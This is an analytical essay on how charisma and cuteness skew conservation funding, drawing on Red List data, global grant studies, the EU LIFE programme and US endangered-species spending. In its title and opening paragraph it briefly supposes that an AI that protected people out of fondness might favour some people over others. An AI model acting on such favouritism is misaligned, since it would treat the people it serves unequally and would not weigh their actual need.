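# Charismatic species and cuteness bias in conservation, and what they suggest about an AI's affection for people

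## What charisma, cuteness and conservation need mean, and how a bias is measured

Charismatic species are animals and plants with wide popular appeal, such as the tiger, the giant panda and the African elephant. They attract far more conservation money, research and public sympathy than other species, while many of the species nearest extinction get nothing. *Who Gets the Lion's Share* (Lee, 2025) summarises a University of Hong Kong study of 25 years of conservation grants, which found that nearly 94 per cent of threatened species received no support. An AI system that protected people out of something like fondness could similarly favour some people over others.

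### The Red List

Most studies of this pattern measure need with the Red List, a catalogue of extinction risk that the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) maintains. Assessors put each species they examine into one of eight categories. Seven are ranked by severity: least concern, near threatened, vulnerable, endangered, critically endangered, extinct in the wild, and extinct. The World Economic Forum's *Over a quarter of species measured are at risk of extinction* (2019) describes least concern as little to no risk of extinction and critically endangered as an extremely high risk. The eighth category, data deficient, is outside the ranking. "Threatened" is a technical term here that covers only vulnerable, endangered and critically endangered species, so it excludes near threatened ones.

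Species can move to a lower-risk category as well as a higher-risk one. The July 2026 Red List update moved the numbat, a small Australian marsupial, from endangered to near threatened, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *La actualización de la Lista Roja eleva a más de 49.500* (2026). Its population had once fallen to about 300 and has since grown to between 2,000 and 3,000. It still occupies only 0.04 per cent of its historical range, so it is far from fully recovered despite the better category.

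The bigger problem is that most species have not been assessed. *Земля наближається до масового вимирання*, an article in the Ukrainian outlet TSN, gives a later count of 180,090 species assessed, 50,633 of them threatened. TSN calls them all animals, but the total includes plants and fungi. Scientists have described more than 1.5 million animal species alone, so even if every assessed species were an animal, only about one in eight animal species would have been assessed.

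Assessors have looked at nearly all birds and mammals but only a small fraction of insects, so the 28 per cent implied by those two totals is the threatened share of assessed species, not of all species. Our World in Data's *Share of species threatened with extinction* (2026) therefore gives a percentage only for groups in which assessors have covered more than 80 per cent of known species.

A species missing from the threatened list may be safe, or nobody may have assessed it. "Data deficient" means that somebody assessed the species but found too little information to judge its risk. The July update had 20,037 such species. Among reptiles, 15 per cent of species are data deficient, and *Exploring gaps, biases, and research priorities in the evidence for reptile conservation* cites evidence that data-deficient and unassessed reptiles are more likely to be threatened than the assessed ones.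 One plausible reason is that an animal with a tiny range is both easy to wipe out and hard to find. The National's *A quarter of species are at risk of extinction, latest assessment finds* (2023) notes that organisms with very limited ranges tend to go unassessed.

These gaps affect funding, because funders consult the list. *A framework for evaluating the impact of the IUCN Red List* gives the example of the Global Environment Facility, a large international fund that uses Red List information when it allocates resources. A neglected group can therefore get stuck, because nobody pays for the surveys that could give the list current evidence of danger, and without that evidence nobody pays for protection. Alice Hughes, one of the researchers behind the Hong Kong study, told Lee that freshwater snails are in roughly this position. They have some of the highest rates of recent extinction and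 some of the most outdated assessments.

### What makes a species charismatic

In *WASP*, Nguyen, Malina and colleagues (2023) describe a survey project on how the public sees nearly 4,000 species. They define charisma as the properties of a species that determine how people perceive and value it, and add that it is subjective and can vary between cultures and periods. A definition that broad is hard to test. In practice, the word "charismatic" combines at least four properties, which often, but not always, occur in the same animal.

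**Cuteness** is the appeal of infant-like features: a large head, large eyes, a round face and a small nose. Psychologists call these features the baby schema, and people tend to respond to them with care. Cuteness is narrower than attractiveness, and the WASP survey has respondents rate animals for cuteness and beauty separately, alongside dangerousness and intelligence. A tiger, for example, scores well on beauty and danger, but people don't respond to an adult tiger as they would to an infant.

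**Large size** is the property with the most data behind it. Nguyen and colleagues cite a review by Berti and colleagues, who combined nine studies of the popularity of more than 13,000 vertebrates and concluded that body size is a good stand-in for charisma. The result covers only vertebrates, and because it is an average, smaller animals such as the koala and the clownfish can still be charismatic.

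**Likeness to humans** covers forward-facing eyes, grasping hands, readable facial expressions and close evolutionary kinship. It overlaps with cuteness, since the human baby is a model for both, but an animal can have one without much of the other. An adult gorilla is much more like a person than a seal pup is, but much less cute.

**Familiarity** is how well people know the animal, and it can be mistaken for any of the other three. Nguyen and colleagues describe an Australian survey by Garnett and colleagues in which respondents' stated preferences implied that they favoured small, colourful, melodious birds. But when asked outright to name the most attractive birds, the same people tended to name large ones that appear often in Australian culture. The researchers attributed this to people knowing those birds better because others had promoted them more. This creates a loop in which promotion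 makes a bird familiar, familiarity makes it a popular answer, and popularity is a reason to promote it again.

The loop also makes one of the cheaper ways to measure charisma unreliable. Many researchers count web searches, Wikipedia traffic or social media posts, which lets them cover thousands of species. But a species can rank high on these counts because campaigns have made it familiar, whatever people think of its looks. Researchers can ask about looks directly in surveys, but these are slower and usually cover a few hundred species at most. Results from the two methods do not agree well, so a study's finding about "charisma" depends a good deal on which one it used.

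Keeping the four apart matters because they call for different remedies. Publicity might help freshwater snails if people ignore them only because they have never heard of them, but it will do less if the problem is that snails have no obvious face. Fear and disgust also make people less willing to conserve a species and can lead to culls.

Popularity can also be bad for an animal. The desert rain frog of Namibia and South Africa became popular online after a video of its odd call went viral. ABC Color reported that, according to IUCN, the attention increased demand for the frogs as pets. The July 2026 update moved the species from near threatened to vulnerable, mainly because of diamond mining and energy infrastructure, so the video was at most an aggravating factor.

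### Flagships and umbrellas

Conservation groups use charisma deliberately. A flagship species is one they choose to raise money or support for a wider cause. The standard example is the giant panda, which has been on the World Wildlife Fund's logo since 1961. A flagship need not be a large mammal, because the right choice depends on the audience. Campaigners have used a blue crab in Chesapeake Bay and a fruit bat on the Tanzanian island of Pemba.

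An umbrella species is one whose protection is expected to protect other species in the same habitat. It usually ranges over a lot of land, and its requirements include those of many species around it. A species can be an umbrella without being a flagship, or the reverse, because flagship status depends on how people respond to the species rather than on its ecology. The African bush elephant can serve as both, but Nguyen and colleagues call such cases limited, and protecting the elephant does not protect species that live elsewhere.

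The distinction affects how to interpret a budget that favors a few species, because money spent on a good umbrella species also benefits animals the budget doesn't list.

### Biased compared with what?

A group of species can get a large share of conservation money without that share being unfair. Whether the share is biased depends on what the group should have received, and there are several possible baselines.

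The simplest baseline is the **number of species**, by which a group with a tenth of the species should get about a tenth of the attention. *Taxonomic Bias Persists in Ecology and Evolution Research Despite Decades of Concern* defines bias this way, as attention out of proportion to a group's diversity. This baseline is sensible for research, where the aim is to understand life in general. It is odd for money meant to rescue species, since most species on the Red List are listed as least concern and don't need rescuing.

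Using the **number of threatened species** as the baseline fixes that. *Global shortfalls in documented actions to conserve biodiversity* states that threatened species are by definition the ones in need of assistance. An outside expert who commented on the Hong Kong study for Science Media Centre España also assumed that scarce funds should usually go to the most threatened species. TSN's figures put 41 per cent of amphibians and 11 per cent of birds in the threatened categories, so this baseline would assign a group of amphibians nearly four times as much as a group of birds with the same number of species. Its weakness is that every gap in the Red List carries over to it.

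A third possibility is **extinction prevented per dollar**. Two species can be equally close to extinction while one needs a fence and the other needs an international fishing agreement. If the aim is to lose as few species as possible, money should go where it prevents the most extinctions, which may not be where the danger is greatest. *Prioritisation to prevent extinction* argues that some ranking of this kind is unavoidable, because around a million species are at risk and funds are inadequate, and that planners should state their objectives and constraints openly.

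Triage is the uncomfortable form of setting priorities, in which conservationists give up on the species that are hardest to save. Some have proposed this for the vaquita, a small and nearly extinct porpoise. *Conservation resource allocation, small population resiliency, and the fallacy of conservation triage* rejects the proposal. It accepts that priorities may have to shift but argues that conservationists don't have to abandon any species, and should instead work out how much money all species need and how to raise it. That is a fair point about the size of the budget, but it doesn't help much with dividing the money available this year.

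Something like triage may already happen without anyone deciding on it. *Too threatened to try*, a study of research on rays and skates, found that endangered and critically endangered species got less attention than vulnerable and near threatened ones, unless they were accessible or charismatic. The study suggests that beyond a certain level of threat, a species becomes too difficult to work on.

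The last candidate, **capacity to suffer**, comes from a different tradition, one based on sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain. Suffering happens to individuals, whereas threat is a property of a species. The last rat of its kind feels no more pain in a trap than a common rat does, and there are vastly more common rats. Among cycads, an ancient group of seed plants, 71 per cent of species are threatened, but as far as anyone knows cycads cannot suffer, so on this baseline they would get nothing for their own sake.

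Preventing extinction and preventing suffering can therefore require opposite actions. The numbat recovered partly because conservationists controlled the introduced cats and foxes that prey on it, which often means killing them. That is money well spent if the goal is to prevent extinctions. Someone who counts suffering has to weigh the deaths of the cats and foxes against the deaths of the animals they would have eaten, regardless of how rare the numbat is.

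### The representation ratio

Once there is a baseline, the comparison is a single division:

representation ratio = (the group's share of the funding) ÷ (the group's share of the baseline)

A ratio of 1 means funding is proportional. A ratio of 4 means the group gets four times its proportional share, and a ratio of 0.25 means it gets a quarter of that share.

An imaginary island has 1,000 animal species: 100 mammals, 200 frogs and 700 beetles. Assessors list 50 of the mammals, 40 of the frogs and 10 of the beetles as threatened. The island spends $1 million a year on conservation, with $500,000 going to mammals, $400,000 to frogs and $100,000 to beetles.

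Measured by number of species, the budget appears biased towards furry animals. Mammals get 50 per cent of the money and are 10 per cent of the species, so their ratio is 50 ÷ 10 = 5, while the ratio for beetles is 10 ÷ 70, or about 0.14. Measured by number of threatened species, the same budget is fair, because mammals are 50 of the 100 threatened species, which gives them a ratio of 50 ÷ 50 = 1, and frogs and beetles also have a ratio of 1.

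Now suppose assessors have looked at only 50 of the 700 beetle species and found 10 of them, or one in five, threatened. If the same share of the rest is threatened, the island has 140 threatened beetle species and 230 threatened species in all, and the beetles' ratio drops to 0.16.

Finally, we can add costs. Suppose it takes $100,000 to save a mammal species, $20,000 for a frog and $10,000 for a beetle, and that every species on the threatened list will die out without help. The same budget would prevent the most extinctions by saving all 10 listed beetles ($100,000) and all 40 frogs ($800,000), then spending the last $100,000 on one mammal. That plan saves 51 species, while the actual budget saves 35. Compared with that plan, the actual budget gives mammals five times as much money and frogs half as much.

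| Group (invented numbers) | Funding | By number of species | By listed threatened species | With unassessed beetles estimated | By extinctions prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | $500,000 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| Frogs | $400,000 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Beetles | $100,000 | 0.14 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 1.0 |

The table has no column for capacity to suffer. Filling one in would require a count of individual animals and a judgement about how much a frog or a beetle can feel, and the island's accounts include neither.

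Measuring the funding side of the ratio also means deciding which spending belongs to which species. *Towards a taxonomically unbiased European Union biodiversity strategy for 2030* used records from LIFE, the EU's environmental funding programme, and included 835 projects aimed at particular animals but not those aimed at ecosystems in general. The Hong Kong study similarly omits many habitat-level and local efforts, according to Butler Nature's *The bias in saving nature* (2025), which still describes the overall picture as broadly accurate. The omission could be large, since the grants in the Hong Kong study came to about $1.93 billion over 25 years, while one estimate cited in the triage paper puts spending on major conservation programmes at $21.5 billion in a single year.

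A different measure of help gives a much more encouraging figure. *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species* looked at whether a species had any documented conservation action in place, whoever paid for it. In the animal groups that assessors have covered comprehensively, 58.7 per cent of threatened species had at least one. This figure is not directly comparable with the 94 per cent going without support, because the two studies count different things and cover different sets of species. A frog species in a national park may have a documented action but no grant, and it may benefit very little from the park, since a documented action can be minor. Even by this broader measure, critically endangered species were less likely than near threatened ones to have any action recorded.

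## International conservation grants, 1992 to 2016

Guenard, Hughes and colleagues (2025) found that nearly 94 per cent of threatened species received no support. Their study of grants, *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported*, collected about 14,600 conservation projects from 1992 to 2016 and compared which species received money with their Red List categories. The money came from 37 governments and non-governmental organisations (NGOs), and Lee describes it as international conservation funding.

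The grants totaled just under $2 billion over 25 years, an average of about $79 million a year and $135,000 per project. Butler Nature reports the study's estimate that reducing extinction risks would cost roughly $4 billion a year, about 50 times the annual grant spending. Funders could not have covered every threatened species on this budget, however fairly they divided it.

### Where the money went

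Plant Based News' *Conservation Funding Prioritizes Large Mammals Over More Threatened Species, Study Finds* gives the most detailed breakdown by group. Faunalytics' *You Win Some, You Lose Many*, a summary by an animal-advocacy research organisation, adds figures for individual species. The percentages have different denominators, so the table lists the denominator for each one. Dollar sums that no source states are calculated from a total of $1.963 billion.

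| Recipient | Share | Share of what | Approximate sum over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebrates | 82.9% | All money | $1.63 billion |
| Plants | 6.6% | All money | $129 million |
| Invertebrates | 6.6% | All money | $129 million |
| Projects spanning several major groups | 3.7% | All money | $73 million |
| Fungi and algae | Under 0.2% each | All money | Under $4 million each |
| Birds and mammals | 85% | Vertebrate money | $1.38 billion |
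| Amphibians | 2.8% | Probably vertebrate money | $46 million |
| 47 individual species | Nearly 40% | Money for single-species projects | $400 million |

The 47 species in the last row received about a fifth of all the funding. The two-fifths shown there is their share of the money for single-species projects, which Lee puts at 53 per cent of the total. The 47 species received an average of more than $8 million each, and together they received more than plants and invertebrates combined.

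The money was just as concentrated within the favoured groups. *Toward a more effective funding model for conservation* (Hughes, Cannicci and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up article by most of the same team, reports that 86 per cent of mammal funding went to primates, carnivores, whales and dolphins, elephants, and rhinos, which together make up about a third of threatened mammals. Their representation ratio within mammals is 86 ÷ 33, or 2.6, while the ratio for all other mammals, including rodents and bats, is about 0.2. Elephants alone received more than $73.5 million, more than all 12,000 or so reptile species combined. The article also reports that 92 per cent of mammal species received no funding. Many of those species are in no danger, but about a quarter of all mammal species are threatened. Even if funders had supported only threatened mammals, they would have reached only about a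 third of them.

The seven species of sea turtle received 87 per cent of the grant money for reptiles. Crocodiles, tortoises, freshwater turtles, lizards and snakes shared the other 13 per cent, although over a thousand species of lizards and snakes are threatened.

Two of the study's best-known figures are that about 6 per cent of threatened species received any funding and that 29 per cent of the money went to species of least concern. The first is a share of species and the second is a share of money, though they are often quoted together as if they measured the same thing. Most of the money could therefore have gone to threatened species, provided that it went to very few of them. The 29 per cent comes to about $570 million, some of which paid for the more than 500 projects that Faunalytics counts for charismatic species such as the grey wolf and the brown bear, both of least concern.

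### Figures that do not match

Published accounts of the study disagree in several places, though most of the differences have a likely explanation.

Lee gives the total as $1.93 billion, and Plant Based News gives $1.963 billion. The second figure fits better, because $129 million is 6.6 per cent of $1.963 billion but 6.7 per cent of $1.93 billion. Lee also gives plants and "insects" 6 per cent each, while other accounts give invertebrates 6.6 per cent. Lee probably uses "insects" loosely to mean invertebrates, which also include snails, corals and crabs.

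The number of projects is 14,566 in most accounts and "nearly 15,000" in the university's publicity. In a later article, Hughes and colleagues give approximately 8,400 without explaining the number. They may be counting only single-species projects, which made up 57 per cent of the full set, or about 8,300.

For reptiles, Faunalytics reports that 91 per cent of the money went to turtles and tortoises. This is compatible with 87 per cent going to sea turtles, which would leave about 4 per cent for turtles and tortoises that live on land or in fresh water. Finally, Hughes and colleagues write that almost 30 per cent of the money went to "nonthreatened" species, while the original paper assigns 29 per cent to species of least concern. The non-threatened share should be somewhat higher than 29 per cent if any near threatened species received grants.

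### The amphibian gap

Amphibians are the most threatened class of vertebrates but received very little funding. Their representation ratio depends on what the 2.8 per cent is a share of, which the sources leave unclear. Plant Based News gives the figure directly after the share of vertebrate money that went to birds and mammals, which suggests that it is also a share of vertebrate money. Amphibians would then have received 2.3 per cent of all funding, which agrees with the "barely 2%" that the ecologist Andy Green cites in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conservation efforts focus on a few popular species* (2025). Faunalytics instead presents "less than 3%" as a share of all conservation funding.

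The baseline is clearer. Amphibians make up about a quarter of threatened vertebrate species, so the matching figure is their share of vertebrate money:

2.8 ÷ 25 = 0.11

If the 2.8 per cent is a share of all money, amphibians got 3.4 per cent (2.8 ÷ 82.9) of the money for vertebrates, and the ratio is 0.14. On either reading, they received between a ninth and a seventh of a proportional share.

Dividing by 41 per cent would be a mistake, because that is the share of amphibian species that are threatened, not the amphibians' share of threatened vertebrates. Butler Nature seems to have made the reverse mistake, since it puts about a quarter of amphibian species at risk. It also gives amphibians 2.5 per cent of "recent" funding. That may be consistent with 2.8 per cent for the whole period, since Guenard and colleagues found that support for amphibians was falling.

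The gap looks even larger in dollars. *Global shortfalls in documented actions to conserve biodiversity* counted 2,220 threatened amphibian species, 1,295 threatened bird species and 1,258 threatened mammal species, excluding purely marine species. Dividing each group's grants by its number of threatened species gives about $21,000 per species for amphibians over 25 years, or about $800 a year, and about $540,000 for birds and mammals, more than twenty times as much. Some of the bird and mammal money went to species that aren't threatened, so these figures compare budgets with need and don't show what a typical threatened mammal received.

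More money could pay for amphibian conservation work that is not being done. Amphibian Ark's *A new global synthesis highlights the funding gap for amphibian conservation* reports that conservationists have identified 424 amphibian species in urgent need of captive breeding, and that only about 20 per cent of them have active programmes, which leaves some 340 species without one. Amphibian Ark raises money for this kind of breeding, so it has an interest in these figures. IUCN's *Urgent scaling up of investment in amphibian conservation* (2025), a resolution, calls the conservation community's response "grossly inadequate". Neither document is independent evidence about grants, because Amphibian Ark cites Guenard and colleagues for the funding gap, and the resolution cites "recent research" that may well be the same study.

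### The European Union's LIFE programme

*Towards a taxonomically unbiased European Union biodiversity strategy for 2030* found a similar pattern in a different set of accounts. The 835 LIFE projects it covered, from 1992 to 2018, spent about €970 million on vertebrates and €150 million on invertebrates. Europe has around 1,800 known vertebrate species and 130,300 known invertebrate species, so spending per species was about €539,000 for vertebrates and €1,150 for invertebrates, a 468-fold difference.

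Nearly all of that difference comes from which species received any money. LIFE projects covered 410 vertebrate species, or 23 per cent of the European total, but only 78 invertebrate species, or 0.06 per cent. Among the species that received money, vertebrates averaged about €2.4 million each and invertebrates about €1.9 million.

The baseline for the 468 figure is the number of species. Nobody can calculate an equivalent figure for threatened species, because assessors have evaluated so few invertebrates.

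The LIFE study also tested whether a species' extinction risk (its Red List category), body size or popularity (its average number of Google searches between 2010 and 2019) predicted how many projects it received. The statistical model accounted for similarities between related species. Only popularity had a significant effect, with each one-unit increase on the study's logarithmic scale associated with about a fifth more projects. Most projects went to species listed as least concern or near threatened.

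### Is charisma the cause?

Benoit Guénard, who led the grants study, told Lee that funders appear to rely on the "charisma" of species. The LIFE result is the most direct support for this, but it has weaknesses. Most of the projects began before or during the years when the researchers measured searches, so the funding may have caused some of the popularity. Body size and popularity were also correlated closely enough that part of the measured effect of popularity could be due to size. Since every species in the database had at least one project, the model can't explain why more than 99.9 per cent of invertebrates had none.

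The freshwater pearl mussel, an invertebrate that has no face and is mostly inactive, does not fit the pattern well, because it was the subject of a few high-budget LIFE projects. It lives in many EU countries, as do the wolf, the lynx and the brown bear. The LIFE study suggests that widespread species are more likely to attract grants because more researchers can apply for them. This could skew funding toward well-known animals even if the officials awarding it had no preference.

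Applicants also respond to what they expect funders to like. Alice Hughes told Lee she had lost count of collaborators who switched to a different group of organisms because theirs was hard to fund. A shortage of good proposals about frogs or snails may therefore result partly from earlier funding decisions.

Extinction risk explains some of the pattern among reptiles. *Exploring gaps, biases, and research priorities in the evidence for reptile conservation* reports that 66 per cent of turtle and tortoise species are threatened, compared with 17 per cent of lizards and snakes, so a funder who cared only about extinction would spend more per species on turtles. But extinction risk does not explain why the seven sea turtle species received more than twenty times as much as all other turtles and tortoises combined.

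**Cost** could account for more of the gap, since a wolf or an elephant needs far more land than a frog that lives in a single valley. But the published accounts of the grants study don't include the cost of saving each species, so nobody can say how much of the gap it explains. The cost difference would have to be very large to explain the twentyfold gap between amphibians and the birds and mammals. High costs also don't explain why species of least concern received $570 million, if the aim was to prevent global extinction.

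The Red List categories describe the danger to a species across its whole range, and a government may reasonably want to keep its own last bears even when bears are plentiful elsewhere. Hughes and colleagues consider it a misuse of international money to fund such efforts. Their example is the Eurasian otter, which lives in more than 81 countries and is not threatened, but is often the subject of grants.

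Missing assessments are a bigger problem for comparisons between major groups. According to Plant Based News, IUCN has assessed 80 per cent of vertebrate species but only 18 per cent of plants, 1.8 per cent of invertebrates and 0.4 per cent of fungi. Funders who follow the Red List closely will therefore neglect most invertebrates, even if they don't dislike them. *Downlisting and recovery of species assessed by the IUCN* names four funding programmes that give priority to species in particular Red List categories, including the Mohamed bin Zayed Species Conservation Fund, which favours endangered and critically endangered species. Three of the four also favour data deficient species, but none lists species that nobody has evaluated. Scientists study popular animals more, which contributes to these gaps, so charisma may still influence funding indirectly.

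Nearly all mammals have been assessed, so missing assessments can't explain the uneven funding among them. Funders could look up which bats and rodents were threatened, but they still gave most of the money for mammals to primates, carnivores and a few very large animals. This is the best evidence in the grants data that something like appeal affects funding, although cost may also play a part.

**Habitat work** helps species that no grant mentions, and the grants study omits much of it. *Global shortfalls* gives an idea of how much difference this makes. Of the 5,963 threatened species it covered, nearly all of them land animals and plants, 58 per cent had neither adequate habitat protection nor any other documented action. The figure falls to 19 per cent if a species counts as protected when any part of its range lies inside a protected area.

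Amphibians also did worse on the stricter test, where 84 per cent of threatened amphibians lacked adequate help, compared with 44 per cent of threatened birds. The study can't distinguish neglected species from those receiving help that nobody entered in a database.

Frogs also face a threat unrelated to their looks. Many are dying of chytrid, a fungal disease that people have spread around the world and that has no effective treatment yet. In *Global shortfalls*, chytrid accounts for 74 per cent of the cases in which a species needed control of an invasive species and wasn't getting it. Until there is a treatment to fund, grants could pay for research into one or for captive breeding.

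All these explanations also apply to grants that ended in 2016, and the study can't show whether funders have changed since then. Hughes and colleagues report that the number of threatened species on the Red List rose from 24,422 in 2018 to 46,418 in 2025, partly because assessors reached groups they had previously neglected. If grants had stayed the same, the share of threatened species receiving money would have fallen by nearly half.

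### Did the funded species recover?

Guenard and colleagues found no consistent link between the amount of money a species received and the trend in its population, according to Faunalytics. This comparison can't show that the money did nothing, because funders often choose species that are already declining. If grants slow a steep decline to a gentle one, the species still counts as well funded and declining. A fair test would need to estimate what would have happened without the money.

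Evidence about conservation actions is a little more encouraging. *Global shortfalls* found that 41 of the threatened species it studied moved to a lower risk category between 2006 and 2020 because their situation had actually improved, while 279 moved to a higher one because theirs had actually worsened. Only 15 per cent of the improving species had no documented conservation action, compared with 33 per cent of the worsening ones. This is what one would expect if conservation works, but most of the worsening species had also received some attention, and it was not enough. The Red List is also slow to register success, because assessors move a species to a lower category only after it has met the criteria for that category for at least five years.

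The LIFE study cites large carnivores in Europe, some of which have been returning after steady support from the programme. Funding these charismatic animals has apparently worked, but their return doesn't show whether the same money would have achieved more for other species.

### Changing how funders choose

Hughes and colleagues want funders to choose species by explicit criteria. They propose a central database of conservation funding, possibly hosted by the Global Environment Facility, so that funders can see what others already support. Guidelines would then rank species by range size, vulnerability to extinction and how much scientists know about them. Each country would have a list of species that should receive international money, and species with outdated or missing assessments would get priority.

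They also propose a cap on international government funding for the most heavily funded species, and a lower priority for species that private foundations already support. Elephants are their main example. In many regions, elephants have filled so much of the available habitat that managers use contraception to limit their numbers, and the article argues that more elephant research there is inefficient. The argument is good for those regions but weaker for places where elephants are still in trouble. A cap could also hurt other species if popular animals bring in money that pays for their protection.

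Hughes and colleagues also propose adding experts on a wider range of organisms to the panels that award grants. Panels may contain a disproportionate number of past grant winners, who are likely to know the species that funders already favour. The proposed criteria for choosing species omit cost. Ranking species by how endangered they are and how little is known about them would move money towards neglected groups, but it could also send a lot of money to species that are very expensive to save.

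Some influences on funders have little to do with species. Eklund, Vuola and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of funding fads and donor interests on international aid for conservation in Madagascar*, traced international aid for biodiversity to Madagascar from 1990 to 2018 and interviewed 15 people who worked in conservation there. They found commitments of $986 million in 2018 dollars. This is half the total in the grants study, for one country, although it includes the full value of projects that mixed conservation with development. The United States, Germany and the World Bank provided more than 60 per cent of the money.

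Politics affected much of the funding. It peaked in 2004, after President Ravalomanana promised to triple Madagascar's protected areas, and reached its lowest point in 2010 after a coup. The United States concentrated on protected areas, while France tended to support restoration and changes in people's behaviour. Interviewees described a series of fashions, from research to new parks to small development projects. Some park managers wanted to protect existing forest but felt pressure to plant trees because money was available for planting.

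Donors also wanted visible results. A staff member at an international NGO said donors were eager to build a dam or a school with their logo on it, but "You can't put your logo on surveillance." Patrols were among the hardest things to fund, although the interviewee considered them a park's core activity. Most projects lasted one to four years, so managers spent much of their time looking for the next grant.

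Fifteen interviews is a small sample, and the researchers found some of the participants through their own contacts. They sorted the aid by type of action and recipient, not by species, so their results can't show whether lemurs attracted more money than frogs. The results do suggest that better rankings of species would solve only part of the problem. Donors were reluctant to pay for patrols, which protect a park's frogs as well as its lemurs, no matter which species needed them most.

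## Endangered species spending in the United States

The United States has ranked its endangered species since 1983. The Fish and Wildlife Service, which handles most of these species, reports each year how much federal and state agencies spent on each one, so researchers can compare what the government spends with what its own rules recommend.

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 is the legal basis for this spending. In *Decision-Making in Endangered Species Management*, Borck splits the process into two decisions. The Fish and Wildlife Service first decides whether to list a species as endangered or threatened. "Threatened" in this law means likely to become endangered, which is narrower than the Red List term. Anyone can nominate a species, and the Service takes public comments and consults three outside experts before it decides. Listing restricts what landowners and federal agencies may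 do to the species. Federal and state agencies then decide how much to spend on its recovery.

According to the magazine Choices, Congress required officials to base listing decisions only on the best available science and prohibited economic criteria. If officials follow the law, an animal's looks should not affect whether it gets listed.

### The priority number

To guide spending, the US Fish and Wildlife Service gives each listed species a priority number from 1 (most urgent) to 18. Moore, Stokes and colleagues, in *Noah's Ark in a Warming World*, describe the order as lexicographic, which means that officials compare the degree of threat first, use the potential for recovery to break ties, and use taxonomic distinctiveness to break any ties that remain.

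Threat has three levels, recovery potential has two, and distinctiveness has three (the only species in its genus, an ordinary species, or a subspecies), which makes 18 combinations. If 1 is the most urgent level of each, the full table in Borck's article reduces to one line:

priority number = 6 × (threat − 1) + 3 × (recovery potential − 1) + distinctiveness

A subspecies (3) under high threat (0) with poor prospects (3) scores 6. The only member of a genus (1), under medium threat (6) with good prospects (0), scores 7. Lower scores take priority, so the subspecies goes first even though it is less distinctive and harder to save.

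The Service adds the letter C if protecting the species conflicts with economic development. The letter is only a tiebreaker, so a species ranked 6C should come before one ranked 6 but after one ranked 5. The ranking includes neither the cost of saving a species nor its popularity.

### Scientific and visceral variables

In *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation*, Metrick and Weitzman (1996) tested how well "scientific" and "visceral" characteristics of a species explained the government's choices. The scientific characteristics were how endangered and how taxonomically unusual the species was. The visceral ones were its physical size and how far people consider it a "higher form of life", for which the study used its class, such as mammal or fish. They concluded that the visceral characteristics played a much greater role.

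Metrick and Weitzman's most surprising finding, in the 1994 working paper *Patterns of behavior in biodiversity preservation*, was that agencies spent more on animals at lower risk of extinction than on those at higher risk. Their examples of charismatic species in relatively little danger were the bald eagle, the Florida scrub jay and the grizzly bear.

Harvard Magazine's *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1999) compares spending on two species. Governments spent $12.6 million on the grizzly bear from 1989 to 1991, although Alaska and Canada had viable populations. They spent less than $10,000 on the sand skink, a small, genetically distinct Florida lizard in real danger of extinction.

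Conflict with development also affected spending far more than it should under the rules. University of Texas at Austin's *The Noah's Ark Problem* (2014), a blog post based mostly on class notes, says Metrick and Weitzman found this conflict had about ten times the effect of the priority ranking.

### Borck's re-estimation

Borck repeated the analysis with more species and with spending from 1989 to 1997. He measured threat on a scale of 1 (critically imperilled) to 5 (secure) from The Nature Conservancy, a private conservation group. The listing model covered 678 vertebrates with scores of 3 or lower.

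In this model, a bird 55 centimetres long with a score of 2 has a 72 per cent chance of being on the list. At the same length and score, the chance is 64 per cent for a reptile, 59 per cent for a mammal, 38 per cent for a fish and 17 per cent for an amphibian. Threat also has a large effect. If the fish's score worsens from 2 to 1, its chance rises to more than 70 per cent. Size has a smaller effect. For a fish with a score of 2, the coefficients imply a chance of about 28 per cent if it is 10 centimetres long and 42 per cent if it is a metre long.

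Some of this pattern may come from older rules. Until Congress amended the law in 1982, the Service could openly favour large, popular animals. When Borck removed the 152 species listed before then, the effect of body size fell by about three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. *The Effectiveness of Listing under the U.S. Endangered Species Act* finds that the 1982 reform concentrated listing on scientific considerations. Borck's results fit that conclusion for body size but not for taxonomic class, because the differences between birds, fish and amphibians remained.

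Size had a much clearer effect on spending. The table converts the coefficients from one of Borck's models, which covered 260 listed vertebrates, into multiples of annual spending. Each row compares two species that are alike in the model's other variables.

| Difference between the two species | Ratio of spending |
|---|---|
| One is twice as long | 1.5 |
| One is a step safer on the Nature Conservancy score | 2.3 |
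| One is a single place higher in the priority ranking | 1.06 |
| One has priority 1 and the other priority 18 | 2.5 |
| One conflicts with development | 4.1 |

The tiebreaker therefore affected spending more than the entire ranking did. A bottom-ranked species that conflicted with development could be expected to receive more money than a top-ranked species that didn't.

In another model, species received 2.3 times as much funding if one of their home states had a senator on the subcommittee that handles the Interior Department's budget. Borck warns against reading any of these associations as causal.

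Mammals received about as much money as fish of the same size and threat score, while birds received about twice as much and reptiles about a fifth as much. These results don't fit a simple preference for furry animals.

### Why would safer species get more?

Borck, like Metrick and Weitzman, found that more threatened species received less money. Metrick and Weitzman explained this by the model's lack of a measure of charisma. If society has always taken better care of charismatic animals, those on the endangered list will tend to be in less danger than the other listed species. In a model without charisma, their extra funding would then appear to result from their relative safety.

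The listing process could produce the same pattern. If people nominated obscure species only when they were nearly extinct, but famous ones as soon as they declined, the safer species on the list would be mostly famous ones. Borck points out that awareness could have this effect even if nobody found the animals appealing, and his data included no measure of awareness or charisma. He tried correcting statistically for which species get listed, and safer species still received more money.

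Low recovery potential explains some of the difference. Species with low potential received about half as much as those with high potential, in line with the priority system. But the backwards relationship remained in the model that accounted for recovery potential. Borck had no data on what each species would cost to save and used body size as a rough substitute.

In his lists of the best and worst funded species, sockeye salmon received almost $20 million a year in 1990 dollars, and a small fish called the Clear Creek gambusia received $760. Five of the 15 best-funded vertebrates had the most serious threat score, compared with 12 of the 15 worst-funded.

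### Adding plants and invertebrates

Moore and colleagues revisited the question using spending data from 1993 to 2016 and NatureServe's catalogue of about 64,600 North American species and subspecies. NatureServe is a non-profit that scores extinction risk on a similar five-point scale. The earlier studies had modelled only vertebrates.

Threat again strongly predicted listing. But at the same threat score, a plant's odds of being listed were less than 40 per cent of a mammal's, and an invertebrate's were less than a tenth. There were no significant differences among vertebrate classes. The new estimate for amphibians is very imprecise, though, so this doesn't refute Borck's finding about them.

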